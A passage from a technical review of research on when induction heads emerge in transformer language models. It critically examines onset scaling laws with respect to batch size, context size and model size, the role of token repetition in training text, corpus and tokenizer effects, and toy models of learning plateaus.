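The exponents therefore depend on which runs go into the fit. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same equation to these six configurations alone, the batch exponent averaged 0.47 rather than 0.37, and varied by only about 0.03 between seeds. A thirty-two-fold increase in batch size would cut the number of updates by a factor of 3.6 with an exponent of 0.37 and 5.1 with an exponent of 0.47. The observed factor between batch sizes 16 and 512 is about 4.

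For the earlier model with a batch size of 4, the law predicts an onset at about 19 million tokens, but Aoyama and Wilcox found it between their checkpoints at 32 and 64 million. Part of the gap comes from their threshold method, which dates an onset later than the line fit does. The curvature may explain more of it, since the onset would come at about 29 million tokens if the steeper slope between batch sizes 16 and 128 continued down to 4. As a rule of thumb, the law is accurate to within a factor of about two when the settings resemble those of the fit.

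### How much a correlation of .986 proves

Across the 35 runs, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens before onset have a correlation of .986. This is less decisive than it sounds because both numbers are calculated by multiplying updates by tokens per update, a known factor that the experimenters chose and varied about 4,000-fold.

A high correlation between predicted and observed tokens would be compatible with very different equations for updates. For example, a rule that every run reaches its onset at update 2,000 is plainly wrong, since the real onsets in the table's six configurations lie between about 800 and 20,000 updates. Yet the tokens predicted by this rule would still have a correlation of about .98 with the observed tokens on a logarithmic scale.

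Cross-validation is a better test because it tests predictions of the number of updates directly, on runs left out of the fit. Aoyama and colleagues divided the 35 runs into five groups of seven and predicted each group using the equation fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the held-out runs. The five values were 0.77, 0.90, 0.93, 0.83 and 0.82. Batch size and context size therefore explain most of the variation in the number of updates, a strong result for an equation with three constants.

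Still, a held-out run usually has close neighbours in the fit, such as the same model at half or twice the batch size. The cross-validation therefore tests interpolation and provides little evidence about settings outside the range. The design also leaves most combinations untested. In the smallest model, batch size varied only at a context size of 1,024, and context size varied only at a batch size of 16. The equation assumes that the two effects multiply, so doubling the batch size has the same proportional effect at every context size. If large batches and long contexts provide the same limited benefit, their combined effect should be smaller than the equation predicts.

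The exponents also depend on what the experimenter measures. The table gives the batch and context exponents for four measures of induction, without their minus signs, and the estimated exponent for model size with its 95% confidence interval:

| Measure | Batch size | Context size | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | 0.37 | 0.62 | −0.003 (−0.130 to 0.125) |
| Logit attribution | 0.38 | 0.65 | −0.007 (−0.137 to 0.123) |
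| Recall accuracy | 0.59 | 0.80 | −0.015 (−0.188 to 0.157) |
| Mean rank | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.130 (−0.068 to 0.327) |

The two measures of heads agree closely, but the measures of output do not. For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the equation for recall accuracy gives about 9,200 updates, roughly three times as many as the equation for prefix matching. A run that stopped at 5,000 updates could have clear induction heads but almost no correct copying. Because the batch exponent is larger for accuracy, the ratio falls as the batch grows, to about 1.5 at a batch size of 512.

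### Is the onset really independent of model size?

Aoyama and colleagues describe their law as agnostic to model size. Their evidence is the coefficient θ, which they estimate at −0.003 with a standard error of 0.063. The estimate is very close to zero, but the standard error is too large to exclude an effect of practical importance. Making a model 100 times larger multiplies the number of updates before onset by 100^θ. The 95% interval for this factor runs from about 0.55 to 1.8, so the larger model's onset could come up to 1.8 times earlier or later. Multiplying the batch size by five has an effect of about the same size.

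For mean rank, the central estimate implies that a model 100 times larger needs 1.8 times as many updates, and the upper end of the interval implies 4.5 times as many. This effect isn't statistically significant, and the data leave the effect of model size on this measure very uncertain.

The range of model sizes is also narrower than the paper claims. Aoyama and colleagues write that it spans more than three orders of magnitude, but 50 million to 7 billion parameters is a factor of 140, or slightly more than two orders of magnitude. Without the token tables, the smallest model has only about 14 million parameters, but the range is still less than 500-fold. They also describe the range of tokens per update as five orders of magnitude, but it runs from about 500 to 2 million, which is 3.6.

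Most of that range comes from Pythia, since the GPT-2 models differ only sevenfold in size. All six Pythia models have the same batch size and context size, so neither setting could cause a difference in onset between them. But their available checkpoints near the onset lie at about 0.5, 1 and 2 billion tokens. If one model's score began to rise soon after 1 billion tokens and another's just before 2 billion, their scores at these checkpoints could be much the same. An effect as large as the confidence interval allows would be easy to miss.

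Pythia also strongly influences the rest of the fit. Its six points are at the extreme end for batch size and share the largest context size, and they differ from most of the other points in training text, model design and number of layers. The regression has no terms for these last three differences, so their effects can only appear in the estimates for batch size, context size or parameters. The standard error is calculated as if the 35 onsets were independent after accounting for the three predictors. If the six Pythia models share some other influence on timing, the true uncertainty is larger.

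Another complication is that depth grows with parameter count in the GPT-2 models. If more layers made induction start earlier and more width made it start later, the two effects could cancel in a single coefficient for size. The comparison between the two smallest models, with 50 and 125 million parameters, comes closest to isolating depth. The paper's table of settings lists a width of 1,024 for the 125-million model, but this is probably a misprint, because 1,024 can't be divided equally among twelve heads and the standard GPT-2 width of 768 matches the parameter count. If so, the two models have the same width and differ mainly in depth, with 2 layers in the smaller and 12 in the larger. Their similar timing would then be modest evidence that layers beyond the second have little effect on when induction starts.

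Adding model size to the equation did not improve its predictions of held-out runs, which supports the claim. For prefix matching, the version without size did slightly better in four of the five groups. The similar timing across the full-scale models of Olsson and colleagues also supports it. Together, this evidence makes a large effect of parameter count unlikely among models with at least two layers, but it doesn't establish that the onset is the same at every size. When two such models differ widely in when induction starts, their batch size, context size and training schedule are more likely explanations than their parameter counts.

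### The missing learning rate

The equation has no term for the learning rate because the GPT-2 runs all used the same maximum of 0.0005. Researchers often raise the learning rate when they increase the batch size, since larger batches make updates less noisy and so allow them to be larger. The runs in the fit don't test whether this would make induction start earlier, but if it did, the number of updates needed would fall faster with batch size than the exponent of 0.37 implies.

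Batch size also affected how far through the learning-rate schedule the onset came. With a context size of 1,024 and a batch size of 16, the onset came 5% of the way through the run, when the learning rate was still close to its maximum. At a batch size of 512, it came 43% of the way through, when the learning rate would have fallen to about 60% of its maximum if the cosine curve ended at zero. The lower learning rate may have delayed the onset, so some of the flattening at large batches could be due to the schedule. Training a few large-batch models with a constant learning rate would help to settle this.

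The experiment by Olsson and colleagues shows that onset can depend heavily on settings outside the equation. For their small models, the law predicts onset after about 360 updates, or 375 million tokens. The lower of their two estimates puts the start of the transition at 1 billion tokens, so the prediction is too early by a factor of at least 2.7.

Their long warm-up could explain much of the delay. If the learning rate rose linearly, it had reached only a quarter of its maximum when the law predicts the onset. But the context was also four times as long as any in the fit, and the training text was different, so this one comparison can't separate the causes.

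Long contexts may themselves be a problem for the law. In additional runs with a batch size of 128 and context sizes from 64 to 4,096, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the onset became later again at the longest contexts, even when measured in updates. They suggest that three effects compete. A longer context provides more tokens per update and more repetition within each sequence, and both make induction easier to learn. But the model must also find the right earlier token among more distractors and over greater distances, which delays learning in toy tasks. If the two benefits level off while the search keeps getting harder, longer contexts must eventually delay the onset.

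Aoyama and colleagues present this only as a plausible account and are unsure whether the reversal is systematic. The three-seed averages at a batch size of 16 fit the first part of the account, since increasing the context size from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced the number of updates by only 11%, but they show no reversal. A power law with a fixed negative exponent can't produce a reversal at any context size, so it would be unwise to apply this equation to contexts much beyond 2,048 tokens.

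### An earlier onset and a better model

Aoyama and colleagues tested whether an early onset is a sign of efficient training by comparing the onset with the final loss on text that the models had not seen. They again gave every run a billion tokens, with batch sizes from 4 to 512 at a context size of 1,024.

Induction started after fewer updates as batch size increased throughout this range, although the gain was small beyond a batch size of 128. The final loss improved up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse. With the batch size fixed at 128, the loss also improved and then got worse as context size increased.

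A simple explanation is that the amount of text is fixed, so larger batches mean fewer updates. At a batch size of 4, the model makes about 244,000 noisy updates. At 64 it makes about 15,000 updates, which are more accurate, and at 512 only about 1,900. Past a certain point, the gain in accuracy no longer makes up for the lost updates. The onset in tokens is no better as a guide to the final loss. The law predicts that induction starts earliest at the smallest batch size, after about 2% of the text, compared with 11% at the best batch size, 64.

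In the same experiments, models trained with larger batches ended up with lower prefix-matching scores. Large batches could produce weaker induction heads, or the heads may have had less time to develop. At a batch size of 512, the model had only about 1,100 updates left after induction started, compared with some 58,000 at a batch size of 16. Judged by recall accuracy, the large-batch model seemed not to have learned copying at all, but the mean rank of the right token had already improved abruptly. A longer run would show whether the large-batch model's prefix-matching scores eventually catch up.

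Aoyama and colleagues suggest that predicting the onset of induction could help researchers choose training settings, but their data give only limited support for this. They measured the final loss on 64-token pieces so that models with long contexts would have no advantage from seeing more text. This makes the comparison between context sizes fair, but it also removes most of the cases where induction helps, because few tokens recur in so short a piece. The loss therefore mainly reflects how well a model has learned ordinary short-range prediction. The best batch size would probably also change with a different learning rate or more training text.

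## How much repetition the training text must contain

The onset law roughly predicts when a two-layer model will learn induction, but the model learns it only if copying correctly predicts the next token often enough in the training text. In ordinary prose, a repeated token is often followed by a different token the second time, so a model that always copied would usually be wrong. Researchers have varied how often copying works, first in sequences of images and labels and later in text.

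### Copying against memorising

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label. The model had to predict the label of a ninth character. The characters came from Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. If the ninth character had already occurred in the sequence, the model could also find it there and copy the label that came next. This copying is the same operation as induction, although Chan and colleagues did not look for induction heads.

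The experiments used separate tests for copying and memory. The copying test showed the model two characters that were absent from training, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Memorized labels don't help here, and guessing is right 50% of the time. The memory test used familiar characters, and the ninth, which the model had to label, had not occurred earlier in the sequence.

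Copying depended strongly on clustering, which Chan and colleagues call burstiness. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character had already occurred three times. Another character had too, so the model could not just choose the most common label. As the share of bursty sequences in training increased, models became better at copying and worse at recalling labels from memory. With 90% of sequences bursty, copying also improved as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotating and mirroring the images raised it to 12,800. Other changes that made labels harder to memorise had similar effects, such as giving each character several possible labels (with only one used per sequence) or including more varied drawings of it.

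In these experiments every character was equally common, and no model kept both abilities. In language, a few words are very common and most are rare. Zipf's law describes this approximately, with the probability of the word with rank x proportional to 1/x^α and α close to 1. When Chan and colleagues gave their 12,800 characters such a distribution, the model with α = 1 copied well and memorised the ten most common characters, but never the rare ones. Copying declined with larger exponents, and at α = 3 the three most common characters made up 97% of the data. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, never copied above chance on the same kind of data, even with as many layers and parameters.

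Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found the same pattern in a much smaller network, with two attention layers of one head each and a classifier on top. His items were random vectors instead of drawings. When the network learned to copy, its two heads formed the standard induction circuit. Reddy then replaced both attention layers with a model that has only two adjustable numbers. One sets how strongly each token attends to the token before it, and the other sets how strongly the last item attends to a label that follows a matching item. With the same classifier on top, this model reproduced all the effects of the data, so those effects don't require a deep network.

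In Reddy's explanation, copying and memorising compete during training, and whichever lowers the loss first leaves little error for training the other. More classes and more variation within each class slow memorising, while more copies within a sequence speed up copying. With a Zipfian distribution, the network memorises the common classes early, but the many rare ones keep the loss high enough for copying to develop.

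One of Reddy's results seems to contradict Chan and colleagues. His network always ended up memorising unless every sequence was bursty, whereas theirs copied well with 90% bursty sequences. If an item doesn't occur earlier in its sequence, a network can label it only from memory, so it has to memorise all the labels to reach zero loss, and then it no longer needs to copy. Some of Chan and colleagues' models did drift from copying towards memory during training, so the two experiments may differ mainly in how far memorisation had progressed. When Reddy mixed in sequences with new classes and random labels, so that neither strategy was enough alone, the network learned both. Ordinary text resembles this last mixture because it keeps introducing names and terms that no model could have memorised.

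### Contexts of 4 to 64 tokens

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied the question in language modelling in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* and extended the work in the 2026 paper that contains the onset law. The failure at contexts of 4 to 16 tokens already appeared in the 2025 paper, where they trained for ten epochs on 100 million tokens instead of one epoch on a billion.

Longer training would probably not have helped. The onset law predicts onset at about 9 million tokens for a batch of 16 sequences of 16 tokens, and the run continued for more than a hundred times that many tokens.

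The test for chance is less convincing than the length of the runs. With a context of 4 tokens, the repeated random sequence has only two tokens, so the prefix-matching score averages only two attention weights. Random attention can score so high by chance that Aoyama and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.72, and even a fairly good induction head could score below that. The scores hardly changed during training, which is better evidence than the test.

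Short contexts contain very little to copy. In CC100, the web text these models were trained on, more than 95% of chunks of 4, 8 or 16 tokens have no repeated pair. Because context size changes more than repetition, Aoyama and colleagues isolated repetition by keeping the context at 64 tokens and selecting chunks so that between 30% and 100% of them contained at least one repeated pair. They selected natural chunks because inserting or deleting pairs would have broken the syntax. A context of 1,024 tokens would not have worked, since nearly every chunk of that length contains a repeated pair.

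With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and ended higher, but it started to rise at the same point. At the lowest setting, 30%, Aoyama and colleagues saw no induction heads emerge. Repetition seems to determine whether induction appears and how strong it becomes, while the number of tokens per update has more influence on when it starts. Selecting passages with repeated pairs may also have changed the text in other ways, because such passages probably contain more names, lists and standard phrases.

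Extra repetition had no visible effect on the timing of the onset here, which makes it a less likely reason that a longer context brings the onset forward more than an equally larger batch does. It could still be the reason, because the number of repeated pairs per token in CC100 grows about fivefold between contexts of 64 and 1,024 tokens, which is more than the filter could achieve.

### Frequency and reliability

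Counting the chunks with a repeated pair is a crude measure, since a chunk with one such pair counts as much as a chunk with twenty. Aoyama and colleagues therefore define two quantities for a sequence of n tokens. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that have the same successor as before:

frequency = (1/n) · Σ max(c(w) − 1, 0)

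reliability = Σ max(c(b) − 1, 0) / Σ max(c(w) − 1, 0)

Here c(w) is the number of times token w occurs, and c(b) is the number of times b, a pair of neighbouring tokens, occurs. The sums run over all different tokens and all different pairs. Aoyama and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of ten tokens:

| Token | A | B | C | D | E | F | A | B | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
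| Repeated? | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same successor as before? | | | | | | | yes, B | no, E instead of C | yes, F | no successor |

Four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The pairs AB and EF each occur twice and every other pair occurs once, so there are two repeated pairs for four repeated tokens, and the reliability is 0.5. The last F has no successor, so it cannot start a repeated pair. Leaving it out of the count of repeated tokens would raise the reliability to 2/3, but this makes little difference in a sequence of 64 tokens.

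Multiplying frequency by reliability gives the number of repeated pairs per token, here 0.2. Burstiness, as Chan and colleagues define it, raises both at once, so their experiments could not show which matters more.

Neither quantity accounts for how predictable the pair already was. A second "San Francisco" counts as much as a second mention of an unknown surname, although a model trained on English can predict "Francisco" after "San" without induction. Copying can therefore improve prediction much more in one text than in another with the same score.

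### Sixty models on generated text

Aoyama and colleagues generated their own training text so that they could set the two quantities independently. They counted how often each token follows each other token in CC100, reduced the vocabulary to 10,000 tokens, and sampled 64-token sequences from these statistics. The first 32 tokens of each sequence are all different. After that, earlier tokens reappear at random at one chosen rate, and a repeated token is followed by one of its earlier successors at a second chosen rate.

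They trained one two-layer model for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. With a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed at every reliability of 0.3 or more, but not at 0.1 or 0.2. With a reliability of 0.1, they did not form at any frequency. A smooth curve fitted to the 60 results gives the highest prefix-matching score in the model as

score = σ(4.299 · (0.472 · ln frequency + 1.251 · ln reliability + 2.322))

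where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The mean squared error is 0.019, so a typical prediction is off by about 0.14. Setting the score to 0.5 gives the boundary

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability at the boundary | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The boundary marks fairly strong induction heads rather than the weakest detectable ones, so the model with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 lies slightly below it, even though Aoyama and colleagues count that model as a success.

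The fitted formula weights reliability 2.65 times as heavily as frequency, so if reliability halves, frequency has to rise about sixfold to compensate. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3 produced induction, but a frequency of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.1 did not. Aoyama and colleagues find this notable because both combinations have the same product, and so the same number of repeated pairs.

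Some asymmetry is to be expected from the loss. Suppose that ordinary statistics give an earlier successor a probability of 1%, while it actually returns with probability r. By raising its estimate from 0.01 to r, a model lowers its average loss at that position by

r · ln(r / 0.01) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r) / 0.99)

This is about 0.78 nats for r = 0.3 and 0.14 nats for r = 0.1. Multiplying by frequencies of 0.1 and 0.3, respectively, gives gains of 0.078 and 0.043 nats per token. The gain is nearly twice as large for the more reliable text, even though the number of repeated pairs is the same.

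Another part of the asymmetry may come from the generator. When it copies an earlier successor, the copied token is itself a repeat, and this adds to the frequency. According to the published pseudocode, a nominal frequency a and a reliability r produce an actual frequency in the second half of about

a / (1 − r · (1 − a))

For a = 0.1, this gives 0.14 when r = 0.3 and 0.53 when r = 0.9. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 therefore has four to five times as many repeated pairs as text with the values reversed. Reliability probably matters more than frequency, but the factor of 2.65 likely exaggerates the difference.

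The boundary is in the same place whether measured by logit attribution or prefix matching, but the two measures differ where repetition is heaviest. When both quantities are 0.9, prefix matching is very strong, while logit attribution is only moderate and is lower than at some settings with less repetition. Near the boundary, recall accuracy improves more gradually and again lags behind the measures of attention heads.

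### Nine artificial sources

The 60 models all learned from the statistics of real English. In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues built sources from scratch to see which properties of those statistics induction needs. They varied whether the current token affects what comes next (local dependency), whether tokens fall into groups with similar successors, somewhat like nouns and verbs (categories), and whether token probabilities follow a uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian distribution. Categories can't exist without local dependency, because all tokens then have the same successors. This left nine sources, each tested at three levels of repetition:

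| Source | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.1 | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.3 | Frequency 0.9, reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency and categories, Zipfian | no | yes | yes |
| Dependency and categories, uniform or Gaussian | no | no | yes |
| Dependency only, any distribution | no | no | yes |
| No dependency, any distribution | no | no | no |

These results are for prefix matching. When repetition was rare and unreliable, no source produced induction. When repetition was heavy, the distribution and the categories made no difference. They mattered only near the boundary, where only the source most like natural language, the Zipfian one with categories, produced induction. The text of the 2025 version instead gives the Zipfian source without categories as the exception, but its table shows the one with categories, and all four measures in the later version support the table.

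Aoyama and colleagues compare the Zipfian result with that of Chan and colleagues, but the resemblance is limited. In the image experiments, copying was strongest with a uniform distribution and weakened as skew increased. The benefit of a Zipfian distribution was that the model could also memorise common characters. In the text experiments, skew seems to help induction itself near the boundary. The evidence for this is one successful source out of nine, so the experiment would be worth repeating with more random seeds and more levels of repetition.

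The need for local dependency is also less certain than the table suggests. With heavy repetition, models trained on sources without local dependency had low prefix-matching scores, but their logit attribution, recall accuracy and mean rank all indicated copying. The generator forces tokens to repeat, so the finished text contains dependencies even when the source has none. This explains why models benefit from learning to copy, but not why their prefix-matching scores were low.

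Aoyama and colleagues leave the reason open and suggest that the heads may use another mechanism. That mechanism would need a different attention pattern, which rules out the position-matching version of the circuit because it ends with attention to the same target. In the sequence "A B C … A", a head could instead attend to C and copy B from there, if an earlier head had stored both A and B at that position. Nobody has checked whether these models do this. Until someone does, a low prefix-matching score is weaker evidence against induction on heavily repetitive artificial text than on natural text.

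### Real text below the boundary

In chunks of 64 tokens, CC100 has an average frequency of 0.173 and an average reliability of 0.071. At that frequency, the boundary lies at a reliability of about 0.30, more than four times CC100's actual value. Yet induction develops at this context size, starting at around 21 million tokens.

The definition of the boundary could explain part of the gap. The boundary marks a score of 0.5, but in the runs on filtered text, which used the same context size, the plotted scores only reach about 0.4. Lowering the threshold doesn't remove the gap, because even a score of 0.1 would require a reliability of about 0.20, and the formula predicts a score below 0.001 for unfiltered CC100.

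The formula also fails at longer contexts. Since frequency can't exceed 1, the boundary never falls below a reliability of 0.156. At a context size of 1,024, CC100 has a reliability of only 0.138, yet the models had strong induction heads.

Aoyama and colleagues also guess at thresholds for natural text by comparing contexts of 32 tokens, where there is little or no induction, with contexts of 64. They suggest a frequency of 0.1 to 0.2 and a reliability of 0.1 to 0.15. The frequency range fits their measurements, which range from 0.105 to 0.173. The reliability range is too high, since the measured values are 0.049 and 0.071.

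The generator repeats tokens only in the second half, but this explains little of the discrepancy. Repeats in real text also become more common later in a chunk, because there are more earlier tokens to match. The averages for 32 and 64 tokens imply a frequency of about 0.24 in the second half of a CC100 chunk, which lowers the required reliability only from 0.30 to 0.27. Correcting for the generator's extra repeats raises it back to about 0.29.

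Variation is a more promising explanation. The standard deviation of reliability across CC100 chunks of 64 tokens is 0.094, larger than the mean of 0.071. Many chunks must therefore contain nothing to copy, while others are far more repetitive than average. Reliability probably also varies between tokens within a chunk. "The" recurs often with different successors, but the fragments of an unusual surname follow one another every time. A model could learn induction from the surname rather than from "the". The generator applies the same rates to every token, and Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be a sensible imitation of natural language.

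Vocabulary size may matter for the same reason as the number of characters in the image experiments. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has about 25 times fewer possible pairs to memorise than one of 50,257. It also leaves out many of the rare tokens for which copying helps most. Because the generator draws pairs from fixed statistics, the model could often have predicted a repeated pair without copying.

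Generated and real text also differ in how useful a previous-token head is. In the generated text, the next token depends only on the current one, apart from the forced repetition, so knowing the previous token helps only with copying. In real text, it also helps with ordinary prediction, for example in the middle of a phrase or a word split into several tokens. A model trained on real text could therefore form a previous-token head for other reasons and need only the second half of the circuit once copying becomes useful. If so, generated text would require more repetition than real text even if copying were equally useful in both.

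No experiment has separated these explanations. A useful next experiment would keep the average frequency and reliability of the generated text fixed and let the rates vary between chunks or tokens. If induction then appeared at the averages of CC100, variation would be enough to explain the gap. For now, the boundary describes one kind of artificial text at one context size, and it can't be used to judge whether a natural corpus contains enough repetition.

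### Corpora and tokenizers

How much a text repeats depends on where it comes from and how it is split into tokens. Aoyama and colleagues measured both effects for CC100 and three other collections: FineWeb, which also consists of web pages, and Dolma and The Pile, which mix several kinds of text. With the GPT-2 tokenizer, the averages are:

| Corpus | Frequency, 64 tokens | Reliability, 64 tokens | Reliability at the boundary, 64 tokens | Frequency, 1,024 tokens | Reliability, 1,024 tokens |
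|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

CC100 contains the least repetition and The Pile the most, with little difference between FineWeb and Dolma. Document length doesn't explain this order, because Dolma's documents are the longest on average and FineWeb's the shortest. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the kind of text matters more. At 64 tokens, The Pile has twice the frequency of CC100 and five times the reliability, so two small models with identical settings could differ in induction only because they were trained on different corpora.

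The figures for The Pile call for some caution. The formulas count identical tokens in a row as repeats, even though the definition of induction requires A and B to differ. Aoyama and colleagues regard this as harmless because such runs are rare in real text, but The Pile contains a lot of computer code, and the GPT-2 tokenizer splits long indentations into single-space tokens. This probably explains why 4-token chunks from The Pile have a frequency of 0.081 with the GPT-2 tokenizer and 0.008 with the tokenizer of Meta's later LLaMA-3 models. For the other three corpora, the two tokenizers give similar values at this length.

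Tokenizers with smaller vocabularies split more words into fragments, which creates more repetition. On CC100 chunks of 64 tokens, the frequency of repetition is 0.171 with LLaMA-3's tokenizer (128,256 tokens), 0.173 with GPT-2's (50,257) and 0.192 with T5's (32,128). Reliability rises much more, from 0.057 with LLaMA-3's to 0.071 with GPT-2's and 0.095 with T5's, probably because when a split word reappears, its first fragment is usually followed by the same fragment as before.

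These corpora could also be used to test whether the amount of repetition sets the minimum context size. At 16 tokens, The Pile has a frequency of 0.170 and a reliability of 0.171 with the GPT-2 tokenizer. The frequency is about the same as that of CC100 at 64 tokens, and the reliability is more than twice as high. If repetition does set the minimum, a model trained on The Pile might learn induction in contexts of 16 tokens, where the model trained on CC100 failed. Researchers would first have to remove long runs of spaces from the text. Aoyama and colleagues lacked the computing budget to train models on the other corpora, so for now the minimum between 16 and 64 tokens applies only to CC100.

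## Why the wait depends on the task: induction in toy models

In most of these experiments, the measures of induction stay flat for a while and then rise steeply. The reason is hard to find with natural text, because changing the context size also changes the amount of repetition and the number of predictions per update. Several groups have therefore used artificial tasks. Some of these are simple enough that researchers can calculate the length of the plateau, the stretch of training before onset when the loss hardly falls.

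### One relevant token among T

In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues built a task that needs only one ingredient of induction, attention to the right position. Each sequence consists of T random vectors of d numbers. The correct output is W* · x, where x is the last vector and W* is a matrix that stays the same in every sequence. The model has to learn both which position to attend to and the matrix.

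Their model is an attention layer reduced to its essentials. It has one adjustable score per position, which the softmax function turns into attention weights, and a matrix W that multiplies the weighted average of the vectors. At the start, all scores are equal and W is zero. From there, only two numbers matter. One is w, which measures how far W has moved towards W*. The other is Δa, the score of the relevant position minus the score of any other. The attention to the relevant vector is

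α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1) · e^(−Δa))

which is 1/T at the start. While α is small, the two numbers grow at approximately these rates:

growth of w = α / √d

growth of Δa = α · w / √d

At first w grows slowly because the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of the average that W multiplies. While w is zero, Δa doesn't grow at all, because attending to the right vector doesn't improve the output until W contains something about the target. Once w has grown a little, more attention to that vector lowers the loss, so Δa grows. This in turn makes w grow faster, and the feedback between them produces the jump.

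Dividing one rate by the other gives Δa ≈ w²/2, and from this one can work out roughly how a run unfolds. For T = 4,096 and d = 64:

| Share of the plateau elapsed | 0% | 68% | 95% | 99.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attention to the relevant vector | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.18% | 2.2% |
| Fall in the loss so far | 0% | 0.01% | 0.09% | 1.6% |

The loss is nearly useless for tracking progress here. Although w grows from the first update, the loss has fallen by less than a thousandth when 95% of the wait is over.

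### The escape time, calculated and measured

Zucchet and colleagues also let the relevant vector occur B times in the sequence, always at the same positions. (B stood for batch size in the onset law, but here it counts repetitions in the context.) To estimate the length of the plateau, they replaced the equations with linear approximations around the starting point. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε is then

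time ≈ (T · √d / 2B) · ln(2 · ε · T · √d / B)

The square root covers d alone. A root over T as well would conflict with both the derivation and the simulations. When Zucchet and colleagues simulated the model and measured the time until the loss had fallen by 80%, the best fit was

time = 1.51 · T^0.99 · B^(−0.99) · d^0.49

The printed formula predicts how the wait changes with the task much better than it predicts the wait's length. The exponents agree almost exactly with the factor T · √d / B in front of the logarithm, but for T = 4,096, d = 64 and no repetition, the formula gives about 178,000 units of time and the fitted law about 43,700. The gap comes from the linear approximation, which lets attention grow in proportion to 1 + Δa, when it really grows with e^Δa. Keeping the exponential removes the logarithm, and the same equations then give about 1.25 · T · √d / B, or 41,000 units.

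The fitted law gives a wait of 43,700 time units. From that baseline, doubling T raises the wait to 86,700, quadrupling d raises it to 86,100, and doubling the repetitions cuts it to 22,000. For small learning rates, the number of updates is roughly the time divided by the learning rate.

The researchers fitted the ratio T/B in simulations with T fixed at 4,096, so the exponents of T and B are equal by construction. They varied T in separate simulations without repetition, which also closely followed a power law.

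### Repetition across sequences

A token can also be common in the training data as a whole without recurring within any one sequence. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant vector with one fixed vector in a share p of the sequences. The wait then became roughly proportional to

T · √d / √(p² · d + (1 − p)²)

With p = 0.5, this is about a quarter of the wait without repetition when d = 64, and about a sixteenth when d = 1,024. The model quickly learns the part of W* that applies to the common vector. This makes attention to the right position useful, and the increased attention speeds up learning for all other vectors. The jump came earlier even on test sequences without the common vector.

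The benefit is temporary. Rarer vectors get fewer examples, so in the long run the model learns the rest of W* more slowly than it would from varied data.

### The same task in a standard transformer

In the toy model, attention depends only on position. Zucchet and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer, trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They put the relevant vector at a random position in each sequence and marked it with an extra number. The sharp jump remained, but the exponents changed:

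updates = 0.76 · T^0.80 · B^(−0.80) · d^1.29

The optimiser accounts for part of the change. In a comparison with one layer and one head, the exponent of T was 0.57 with Adam and 1.07 with plain gradient descent, the optimiser assumed in the toy analysis. On hard versions of the task, plain gradient descent needed almost a hundred times as many updates as Adam. Keeping the position fixed also roughly halved the exponent of T. With repetition across sequences, no power law fitted well, but more repetition still shortened the wait.

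Model size had little effect on the length of the plateau. The fitted exponents imply that doubling the number of layers lengthened it by about 4%, and doubling the number of heads, which also widened the network, by about 12%. The researchers did not adjust the learning rate for each size, so even these small effects may be artefacts. The result is consistent with the near-zero effect of size in the GPT-2 runs. However, the toy task needs only one attention step, so it can't show what a second layer contributes to induction.

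### Associative recall

Zucchet and colleagues then turned to a task that an induction head can solve. Each sequence consists of pairs of tokens, followed by a single token that has already appeared as the first half of a pair. The model must predict the second half of that pair. After "Y I A X U R Z Y C A Z", the answer is Y, because the sequence contains the pair "Z Y".

They trained a transformer with four layers and dated the onset at 5% accuracy. The model used its third layer to combine each token with its predecessor and its fourth to select the answer. Both attention patterns sharpened at the same time, so there was only one jump. The fitted law was

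updates = 0.55 · (vocabulary size)^0.79 · (number of pairs)^2.25

The table shows the factor by which each change multiplies the wait:

| Change | Toy model | Two-layer transformer, same task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many tokens or pairs | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Four times the dimension or vocabulary | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Twice as many repetitions in the context | 0.50 | 0.57 | no fitted law |

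The number of pairs matters far more than sequence length did before. Zucchet and colleagues suspect this is because the model has to learn two attention patterns together, each of which adds to the exponent, but they did not test this explanation.

Repetition within the context made induction appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across sequences up to two times sooner, as measured on test sequences without repetition. With too much repetition, the model learned to choose the most frequent second half of a pair. This shortcut requires no matching and is often right when the final token has occurred several times before. Models that used it did well on their training data but badly on sequences without repetition, though some improved late in training.

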